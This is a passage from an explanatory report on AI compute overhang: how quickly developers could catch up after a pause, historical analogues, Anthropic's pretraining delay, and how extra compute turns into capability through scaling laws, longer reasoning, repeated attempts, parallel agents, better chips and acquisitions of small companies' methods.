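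- If it catches up, its first run after the pause is 25 times the size of its last one, and two years of progress arrive almost at once.
- If it resumes at the old pace, it takes a year to reach five times the old size and another year to reach 25, so it stays two years behind its former schedule.

AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between, but does not know where. Much depends on how heavily a big training run relies on what researchers learned beforehand. AI Impacts asks how good a model the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, then size matters most, and a paused developer can buy that. If it would have been far worse, the research done in those five years matters more. AI Impacts also asks whether a developer could jump straight to a run of 10^28 operations without wasting most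 of them. That is about twenty times what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a large xAI model from 2025.

Lack of experience probably makes such a jump harder, since a run of 10^28 operations would go better if the developer had finished one a tenth of the size a year earlier. A pause would also interrupt the process by which AI progress leads to more progress, as better models bring in revenue, investors, skilled staff and useful data, and help with the research. AI Impacts concludes that these effects make a full catch-up less realistic than it first appears.

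A leap also requires the limit to end suddenly. That could happen if a law expired, a court struck it down, or a government panicked about a foreign rival. Developers might also evade the limit. If regulators raise it a little at a time, the stored compute is released gradually. If it never ends and nobody can evade it, the stored compute makes no difference. Other ways of slowing AI down, such as making chips more expensive or restricting the spread of ideas, do not clearly create an overhang.

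If a pause covered only training, the number of copies of a finished model that could be run would also keep rising. One reader of the post guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run.

### Looking for the same pattern in other technologies

If catching up after a pause were common, we should see it in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs from a database of 135 cost and production records and the 21 case studies in the discontinuity investigation. The researcher found no case that completely fit the pattern of a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the trend as people took advantage of better inputs.

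The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963. Engines had improved a great deal in the meantime. Jet engines had spread from military aircraft to airliners, and private buyers could get them from about 1958. Once somebody put one in a car, the record rose quickly for two years, but it never quite got back to the old trend and then stalled again. Few people were spending much on the record, so this may show only that an obvious improvement to an unimportant technology can go unmade for a long time.

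The graph for optical cables looks even more like an overhang, with a pause and then a fast recovery, but the pause had a technical cause. The next generation needed three design changes at once, while earlier ones had mostly needed one. Alcohol is a better comparison for a ban, because the United States prohibited it from 1920 to 1933, and industry in general had improved by the time it was legal again. The researcher found no usable price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which gives no sign that costs suddenly collapsed. The United States navy between the world wars came up as another possible case in the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, but the size of a navy depends mostly on how threatened a country feels.

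AI Impacts offers some tentative reasons for the lack of examples. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. When American scientists ended a temporary halt on gene-splicing experiments in 1975, they replaced it with strict guidelines. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field that has stopped, and the workers take time to come back. The chips AI uses may also improve more slowly during a pause, since AI is one of their main markets, whereas record-breaking cars are a negligible market for jet engines.

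One reader commented below the AI Impacts post that AI may be unusual because its bottleneck may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause, whereas the bottleneck in many fields is research on the technology itself. This argument is strongest for a pause that stops new training runs but lets companies keep selling access to existing models. Serving customers would still require chips, so factories would still have a reason to make them. If AI products were banned too, much of that demand would disappear. The historical search is therefore decent evidence against assuming a full catch-up, but weaker evidence about a narrow pause on training.

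### How growing compute could shorten a rival's catch-up time

A developer can also speed up after a pause without immediately returning to the trend. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Each country's compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. Research pace rises with the square root of the compute used for research, so quadrupling that compute doubles the pace for an AI model of the same ability.

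The follower makes progress in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

The second term represents ideas that spread from the leader. At the start, these ideas supply about 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops but the follower continues, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap, because it has less left to copy as it catches up. By the end, it depends almost entirely on its own, slower research.

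Gan then supposes that both countries pause, and that the follower later resumes in secret. The gap in ability has not changed, but the follower now has more compute to close it with.

| Length of pause so far | Compute | Research pace at the same ability | Follower's catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1× | 1× | 12 months |
| 12 months | 4× | 2× | 8.61 months |
| 24 months | 16× | 4× | 5.74 months |

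Although research is four times as fast, catch-up time falls by less than three quarters because ideas still spread at the old rate. Even so, the drop is large enough to break an agreement. If inspectors need ten months to discover a secret program, they would find it with two months to spare at the beginning of the pause. A year later, the follower would overtake the leader before they found it.

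Gan also calculates how long both countries would have reason to keep to the agreement. As catch-up gets faster, inspectors must detect cheating at a higher rate to deter it, which costs more. In the main example, the cost exceeds the benefit once catch-up takes less than 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts 31.8 months.

Gan says the inputs are illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the values that the two countries place on survival and on winning aren't based on evidence. The result also depends on chip production continuing at full speed. If a pause cut demand so much that compute only doubled each year, compute would grow fourfold in two years instead of sixteenfold, and catch-up would still take at least 8.6 months.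 Still, the model shows that a fixed gap in ability can become less protective over time, and that progress can be faster after a pause without leaping instantly.

### Why a six-week delay may cost only a few days

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the internal numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

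The AI Futures Project's model gives a very different figure. In it, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

The six-week figure is the delay to the start of one training run, while the figure of two to three days is the delay to AI as a whole becoming dangerous. During the six weeks, Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, find better training methods and improve existing models, and the chips reserved for pretraining can do other work. One reader of the announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) posted as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for later stages of training.

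The new model also benefits from starting late. If Anthropic's compute grows fourfold a year, it has about 17 percent more after six weeks. A run that would have taken 90 days in November would take about 77 days in January, which recovers 13 of the 42 lost days before counting any improvement in methods. The estimate of two to three days implies that extra compute and other research recover nearly all of the delay, much as in the catch-up model. A run delayed by a complete halt to research should not be expected to catch up as well, because nobody would have been making the improvements that allow it to do so.

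A shorter delay can matter more if it happens repeatedly. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model in its own research. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Using the group's takeoff model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Research continues during each wait, but with a slightly older model, and the lost time adds up.

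Cutting the compute available for research has a much larger estimated effect. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year. Such a limit would itself create an overhang, because a company that had previously used 64 percent of its compute for this research could return to that share when the limit ended. This would more than quadruple its research compute without adding any chips.

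## Converting extra compute or better chips into capability

Ten times the compute rarely makes an AI system ten times as capable, and the size of the gain depends on how the developer uses the compute. The developer can train a larger model, which takes weeks or months. As soon as the chips are available, it can also give an existing model more time to reason about each task, let it make more attempts, or run more copies at once.

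A tenfold increase is a convenient size to study because it's close to one year of ordinary growth. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, by multiplying yearly rates of 1.5 for hardware improvements, 2.5 for spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms. It also says that nobody can definitively say how compute turns into capability. If capability rises in proportion to compute, both will grow exponentially, but if each further step in capability needs several times more compute than the last, progress will be slow. There are now good measurements for particular uses of compute, though.

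### Training a larger model

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and researchers average this over a large body of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when a developer spends training compute well, the loss follows a power law:

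loss = (constant ÷ compute)^0.05

Ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11 percent, because 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute.

This formula treats all of the loss as removable, but most sentences can continue in several reasonable ways, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Later formulas separate this floor from the *reducible loss*, the part that better training can remove. The best-known one comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the original fit and recalculated it:

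loss = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

N is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens. As N and D grow, the predicted loss approaches a floor of 1.82. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, and the best way to use more of it is to increase N and D by about the same factor. Ten times the compute is therefore enough to train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text.

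Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives these results for it and for two larger versions.

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 times as much | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 times as much | 0.069 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold increase cuts the reducible loss by 34 percent but the total loss by less than 3 percent, because most of the total is the floor. The two kinds of loss are easy to confuse when quoting an exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies report an exponent of about 0.05 when they fit a formula with no floor. Chinchilla's original exponent of about 0.15 applies only to reducible loss, where it means a cut of about 30 percent for ten times the compute. An assessor who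 applies 0.05 to reducible loss will calculate a cut of only 11 percent and underestimate the gain.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponent for reducible loss is one sixth for current language models, regardless of the details of their data and architecture. Each halving of the reducible loss would then take 64 times the compute. In their view, better designs change the constants in the formula but not the exponent. Experiments in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* also suggest this, as five training algorithms improved at nearly the same rate as compute grew. If this is right, a jump in resources only moves a system along its curve of loss against compute, whereas a better design lowers the whole curve.

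Small projects gain more from each tenfold increase. The curve that best fits the same experiments falls steeply at first and then more gently. On that curve, total loss falls about 14 percent for the first tenfold increase in the range tested and about 9 percent for a later one.

### Why a small change in loss can be a large change on a task

Many tasks require a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 300-step task in 5 percent of attempts. If a larger model makes a third fewer errors, it will complete the same task in 13 percent of attempts. The task length with a 50 percent success rate rises from 69 steps to 104.

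Cutting errors by a third makes the time horizon about one and a half times as long, which is only two months of progress at METR's recent rate. This toy calculation assumes that errors on a task fall as fast as reducible loss, which may be badly wrong for a particular skill. In practice, time horizons have grown much faster relative to effective compute, with both rising about tenfold a year. But developers were also teaching models to reason and use tools during that time, so the trend probably overstates what a larger training run would do alone. Two months and twelve months are reasonable rough bounds on the progress that ten times the training compute would bring.

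Researchers have also measured directly how task scores change with training compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* (2025) finds that the negative logarithm of a model's accuracy follows a power law in training compute, as long as the ratio of text to parameters stays fixed. If each tenfold increase in compute halved that quantity, a model that starts at 20 percent accuracy would reach 45 percent, then 67, then 82, so the gain per increase would shrink from 25 points to 15.

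*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they trained on the same mix of data, even if their sizes or architectures differ. But the relationship between loss and ability varies greatly from task to task, and on some tasks a lower loss doesn't improve the score. An assessor who cares about one dangerous skill therefore needs measurements of that skill in models of several sizes.

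Very large jumps are harder to predict. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and tested it on runs that used up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions got worse as the gap widened. But OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. A developer can do this with a carefully matched series of small models, but an outsider using a published formula shouldn't expect similar accuracy for a project whose compute is about to grow a hundredfold.

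A larger model also takes more compute to run. If training compute rises tenfold and the model becomes 3.2 times as large, each token takes about 3.2 times as many operations, so the same chips can run only about a third as many copies at the same speed.

### Thinking longer

Game-playing programs gave the first clear measurements of how much extra computation improves performance. In its 2016 paper on AlphaGo, DeepMind tested the program on different amounts of hardware, with the same trained networks and two seconds per move. On one machine, going from one graphics chip to eight raised its rating from 2,181 to 2,890. Going from eight chips to 280, with a matching increase in ordinary processors, raised it to 3,168. The first three doublings in graphics chips added an average of about 236 points each, and the next five about 54 each. The largest version would still beat the eight-chip version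 in roughly 83 percent of games.

In 2021, Andy Jones used the board game Hex to compare the effects of compute spent on training and compute used during play. Over much of the range he tested, a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games, which corresponds to a lead of about 120 rating points. A program given ten times as much training compute could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the compute during play. A developer can therefore reach the same strength by adding compute at either stage, and which option takes less compute overall depends on how often the program will play.

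Reasoning models extended this trade to language by using extra compute to write more tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has made some of the most careful measurements of the results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly and replaced old parts of long conversations with summaries, so that a model could keep working after its memory filled up.

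The table shows the average gains for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The last column rescales each gain to show the effect of a tenfold increase in tokens, assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the token budget.

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
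| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench, work at a command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose little only because the budget barely grew, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. HealthBench scores did level off, since a budget over 600 times as large made almost no difference. The gains on the first two benchmarks are averages, and individual models varied widely. The FrontierMath sample also had only 12 problems.

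AISI's cybersecurity tests show a steadier rise. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8 percent of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Even at 50 million, the average attempt cost only about $10.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts these gains into time horizons, but defines a horizon as the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50 percent. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had previously estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, new models would take about 13 months to produce the same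 sevenfold gain in measured horizon that came from using 20 times the tokens.

That is a large capability gain from a jump in resources, and it needs no training. But it is sudden only compared with the smaller test. Anyone with access to the model and a few dollars could already have paid for the longer attempt, so much of the capability may have been available before anyone measured it.

Longer thinking seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, rose with the money and tokens spent on each attempt. Extra spending did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive security benchmark, and the best model reached its top score there at a lower cost than some other models. AISI suggests that weak or missing feedback may also explain the early plateau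 on HealthBench.

Extra thinking also helps better models more. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested leveled off earlier, while the later ones generally kept improving. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for designing analog circuits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11 million tokens per task, while the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34 million. The benchmark did not hold the budgets equal, but the comparison shows that three times the tokens cannot always make up for a weaker model.

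### Making more attempts

Instead of one long attempt, a system can make many separate ones and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99.5 percent chance in fifty. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a model that misinterprets a question tends to do so every time. If the chance of success per attempt is zero, more attempts don't help.

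McFadyen and colleagues tested this by splitting one token budget into ten shorter attempts. They counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

Splitting the token budget across ten short attempts, rather than using it all on one long attempt, helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. On the others, a model needs to do a lot of work before it can succeed, so the short attempts often ran out of tokens. On FrontierMath, splitting helped only above about 9 million tokens. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts.

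These figures hold only if someone can tell which attempt is right. That's easy with a computer-checked proof, and often with software, but much harder with medical advice. In the same study, letting a model submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam raised its score by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when it wasn't.

### Running more copies in parallel

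Copies are most useful when the work divides into separate jobs, such as answering unrelated customer questions. If all the copies work on one problem, they may duplicate each other's work, wait for each other's results or spend time reading messages. A simple formula for this is

output = constant × N^λ

where N is the number of copies and λ (lambda) measures how well the work divides. Economists use the same form for research, where two teams may be chasing the same discovery. If λ is 1, twice as many copies produce twice as much. The lower it is, the less each extra copy adds.

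| Number of copies | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 10 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 631 | 100 | 16 |

Gan's model of a pause assumes the λ = 0.5 pattern for compute, but λ has no standard measured value for AI agents. The right value must also differ between tasks and could change with the number of copies.

Steps that have to happen in order set a firmer limit. If 1 percent of a project can't be divided among copies, then even an unlimited number of copies can finish it at most 100 times as fast as one. Ten thousand copies would already make it 99 times as fast, so another million would add almost nothing.

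### The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used parallel copies of its AI to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. The AI-generated proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started.

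Multiplying these figures gives 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly 100 agent-years. The true total is probably lower, because OpenAI moved some agents over from other problems during the run. The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each if there were 10,000 of them. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". A company could therefore pay for something like a century of machine work and get the result within four days.

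It's tempting to conclude that 10,000 agents achieved what 1,000 could not, but OpenAI reports no matching run with fewer agents. Suppose that progress really does follow the formula above. The same group with a tenth of the agents would then have needed

- 37 days if λ is 1
- 12 days if λ is 0.5
- 6 days if λ is 0.2.

The actual run fits all of these equally well. A single run also depends on luck, because one agent may find the decisive idea early or late.

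OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of its model partway through. Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, then used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. The agents received the solution to a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents had solved that problem in about 50 hours, or about seven agent-months.

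The Navier–Stokes run used up to 176 times as much agent time as the Euler run. But this ratio doesn't measure the value of extra agents either, since the problems were different and the Navier–Stokes agents started with the Euler agents' answer. OpenAI also chose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because the Euler result made it look promising. A proper comparison would give the same model and starting material to groups of, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, and repeat each run several times on problems of similar difficulty. The largest runs would cost millions of dollars, so it would probably make sense to start with easier problems.

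So the result shows what a strong model can do with a very large amount of parallel work, but λ remains unknown. The result also comes from mathematics, where a computer can check the final proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put this proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

### What new chips change besides the amount of compute

Epoch AI's H100-equivalents count chips by their peak arithmetic speed, which leaves out much of what a new generation of chips can change. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chips have to read the parameters that the model is using from memory. When a model writes for a single user in the standard way, its speed therefore has a ceiling:

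tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the parameters read for each token

Nvidia's H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory. The later H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed but can read 4.8 terabytes per second. If a model has to read 70 gigabytes for each token, the H100 can generate at most 48 tokens per second and the H200 at most 69. The two chips count as equal in H100-equivalents, yet the H200 can generate tokens over 40 percent faster. Running more copies of the model on H100s would not make each copy faster.

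A much larger change in speed came in February 2025, when the French company Mistral began running its Le Chat assistant on chips from Cerebras. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole wafer of silicon and keeps the model's parameters in very fast memory on the processor. Cerebras reported about 1,100 tokens per second with Mistral's existing large model, around ten times as fast as popular rival assistants. Users got answers almost at once, although the model was no smarter than before.

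Such a speedup matters more for an agent that works for hours. Writing a million tokens takes 5.6 hours at 50 tokens per second and about 15 minutes at 1,100. If the agent also spends an hour waiting for programs to run, the whole job goes from 6.6 hours to about 1.3, so it is only about five times as fast even though the chips are 22 times as fast.

Speed can look like capability when a test has a time limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, on TerminalBench. With the default time limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher with Codex than with Terminus-2. A longer limit closed most of the gap, so the slower harness had mainly been running out of time. Faster chips could raise a score in the same way. They could also help in real situations with a deadline, such as responding to a cyberattack.

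Memory affects how large a model a company can offer customers. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte if each parameter uses one byte, and it needs more memory for every conversation in progress. A server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's GB200 system, which joins 72 newer chips in one rack, has about 14 terabytes, and a group of 256 Google TPUv7 chips has about 49.

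The links between chips matter because a large model is spread over many chips that must exchange results repeatedly for each token. If the links are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. A company might therefore train a very large model on older hardware but be unable to serve it to many people at a reasonable speed and price. When better-connected systems arrive, it could release that model without changing the design.

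Engineering can get around part of this limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek described running its V3 model on groups of 320 chips spread over 40 ordinary servers. New hardware also arrives gradually, so a company can first offer a larger model to a few customers, at a high price or with strict usage limits, and extend it to everyone as more hardware is installed.

### Comparing the uses of extra compute

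Every row of the table except the last is for chips that are already running, so an assessor can add the time needed to rent, buy or install them. The returns come from different measures and tasks, so they show the general pattern but can't be used to rank the options.

| Use | Typical return | Delay | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a larger model | 10 times the compute cuts reducible loss by about 30 to 34% | Weeks to months | Needs more training text or reuse of old text; the model costs more to run |
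| Think longer | 0 to 12 points per tenfold increase in tokens; on AISI's cyber tasks, 20 times the tokens gave a horizon about 7 times as long | Minutes to days | Levels off when the model can't check its work or the task is beyond it |
| Make more attempts | 2 to 28 points from splitting one budget into ten attempts | None if the attempts run together | Someone must recognize the right answer; attempts repeat the same mistakes |
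| Run more copies | Close to N times the output on separate jobs; N^λ on a shared problem, with λ unknown | Minutes to hours to start | Duplicated work and steps that must happen in order |
| Use faster or better-connected chips | The same answers sooner, about ten times in Mistral's case; larger models become practical to serve | Months to install | Waiting for tools; supply of new systems |

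## Judging what happens when a large company scales up a small one's methods

Since the largest resource jumps go to systems that start small, a small company's method could get one when a large company takes it over. The sequence would go roughly like this:

1. A small team finds a training method that needs less compute than the standard one for the same result.
2. The team tests it on the few chips it can afford.
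3. A large company buys the team, licenses the method, hires the inventors or copies a published description.
4. The company's engineers fit the method into their own software and try it at increasing sizes.
5. The company trains a model with it on most of its chips.

### Why a 250-fold jump may move the frontier only threefold

Suppose a team with 2,000 chips has a method that matches the standard method's results with a third of the compute, and a leading company with 500,000 chips buys the team. In the table, effective compute is the number of chips that would do the same work with the standard method.

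| System | Effective compute before | Effective compute after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small team's | 6,000 | 1,500,000 | 250 times |
| The company's best | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | 3 times |

The team's system gains 250-fold, but it started far behind. The company was already using its chips, so the frontier advances only threefold, from the method's greater efficiency. At the yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a threefold gain equals just under six months of ordinary progress. Part of that growth already comes from better algorithms, so the purchase may partly replace improvements the company would have made anyway.

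The company also gains nothing until it gives the new method more than about 167,000 chips, enough for the new system to surpass the company's existing model. With 50,000 chips, the team's system gets a 25-fold jump but is still equivalent to only 150,000 chips, well below the existing model.

The real factor may be lower than three because the buyer has made its own improvements, which can overlap with the startup's. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured several advances in language-model training separately and then together. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7 times, but the advances together gave only 7.9 times. A startup that compares its method with an older public one will report a larger factor than the buyer can get, so an assessor should compare the new method with the buyer's current one.

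### When the old method cannot do the task at all

An efficiency factor compares how much compute two methods need for the same result, so it breaks down if the old method never gets that result. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give a small example. They studied reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They fitted this curve to the model's success on problems it had not trained on:

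success rate = starting rate + (ceiling − starting rate) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^B)

The ceiling is the success rate the curve approaches with unlimited compute. The midpoint is the amount of compute that produces half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52 percent to 61 percent. On those curves, the old version would never reach 55 percent, even with 500,000 chips, while the new one would reach it with a finite amount of compute. The efficiency factor at 55 percent is therefore infinite, although the ceiling rose by only nine points.

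The effect depends on which tasks the method makes possible. Solving a few more mathematics problems would not change much. But if the method let AI do an important kind of work that no existing system could do at any scale, the company could apply half a million chips to that work as soon as its engineers had the method working. The calculation that gave a threefold gain would then be of little use in predicting the result.

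Claims that the old method would fail at any scale need checking too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that success rates usually level off only late in reinforcement learning, after far more training than most developers can afford. A performance limit estimated from earlier results may be wrong, because a method that seems to have stopped improving may still be improving slowly.

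### Testing a method at several sizes

Gundlach and colleagues express the efficiency factor as a *compute-equivalent gain*:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs for the same result

They assume this can change with scale. In the acquisition example, the team measured a gain of three on 2,000 chips. The table shows the gain the company would get on 500,000 chips under four assumptions.

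| Change in the gain with each tenfold increase in compute | Gain on 500,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Grows by half | 7.9 |
| Stays the same | 3.0 |
| Falls by a third | 1.1 |
| Halves | 0.6 |

In the last case, the company would do better with its old method. A single test on 2,000 chips is consistent with all four rows, so the buyer needs runs at several sizes. It could use 2,000 chips, then 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000, fit a curve to the first three results and check it against the fourth. If all the runs last equally long, these four together cost about a third as much as one run on 500,000 chips. The curve may also show much earlier that the gain is disappearing.

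For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The model's later results closely followed the prediction. With a larger model, they extended the curve from 16,000 to 45,000 chip-hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also found predictions highly reliable in mathematics up to twice the compute, but less consistent for coding and planning. These tests are encouraging, but they extend the curve by a factor of two or three, and the acquisition example requires extending it by a factor of 250.

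A fair test also requires tuning the old method properly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training, with the standard one, AdamW. Adjusting just one AdamW setting, the learning rate, could double its speed in a widely copied training recipe, which is as large a gain as earlier papers had often claimed for new optimizers. The optimizers' rankings also changed late in training, so stopping a comparison halfway can pick the wrong winner.

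### Gains that grow, shrink or reverse

The best-documented gain that grows with scale came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Their fitted curves give the Transformer an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels they give 352 times, even for a Transformer that divides its compute between parameters and text in an outdated way.

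A buyer who saw only the easiest test would have expected an eightfold gain and eventually got a gain in the hundreds. The larger figures are uncertain because the biggest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards, and a small error in the slope becomes a large one when extrapolated to 2023 scale.

Such changes also seem to be rare. Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested each brought less than a twofold gain, and improvements to Transformers after 2017 barely affected how performance grew with compute. The threefold gain in the acquisition example is therefore high for a single ordinary improvement.

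Mixture-of-experts models may be another exception. They contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token, whereas an ordinary dense model uses all its parameters. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* and found that the advantage over dense models grew with training compute. They predicted a more than sevenfold gain for one design at 10^22 operations, then tested the prediction by building a model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token. It slightly outperformed a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model trained on the same trillion tokens. However, a buyer that already trains mixture-of-experts models would not get this gain again. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain from the same technique, so researchers still disagree about how much the gain depends on scale.

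New optimizers show the opposite pattern. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the best ones were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Muon was among the fastest. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), its lead in loss over AdamW fell from 0.057 at 124 million parameters to about 0.04 at 350 million, and was about the same at 760 million. Muon may have a different advantage at large scale. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that on a 72-billion-parameter model, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW while processing twice as much text at each step. Processing more text per step helps a company spread the work over more chips, so a large company that extrapolated only from small runs could have rejected a useful method.

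Khatri and colleagues found that some reinforcement-learning methods looked better than others with little compute but worse with a lot, because their performance rose quickly but levelled off lower. Which method works better can also depend on the task. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that LSTMs can still beat Transformers on some tasks, which a single figure for effective compute cannot show.

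Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some valuable methods may perform worse than existing ones at small scale. A startup would probably abandon such a method, and a large company would be more likely to discover it. This makes a sudden gain from an acquisition less likely, because small teams have trouble recognizing the methods that benefit most from a huge increase in compute.

### What companies have published before and after

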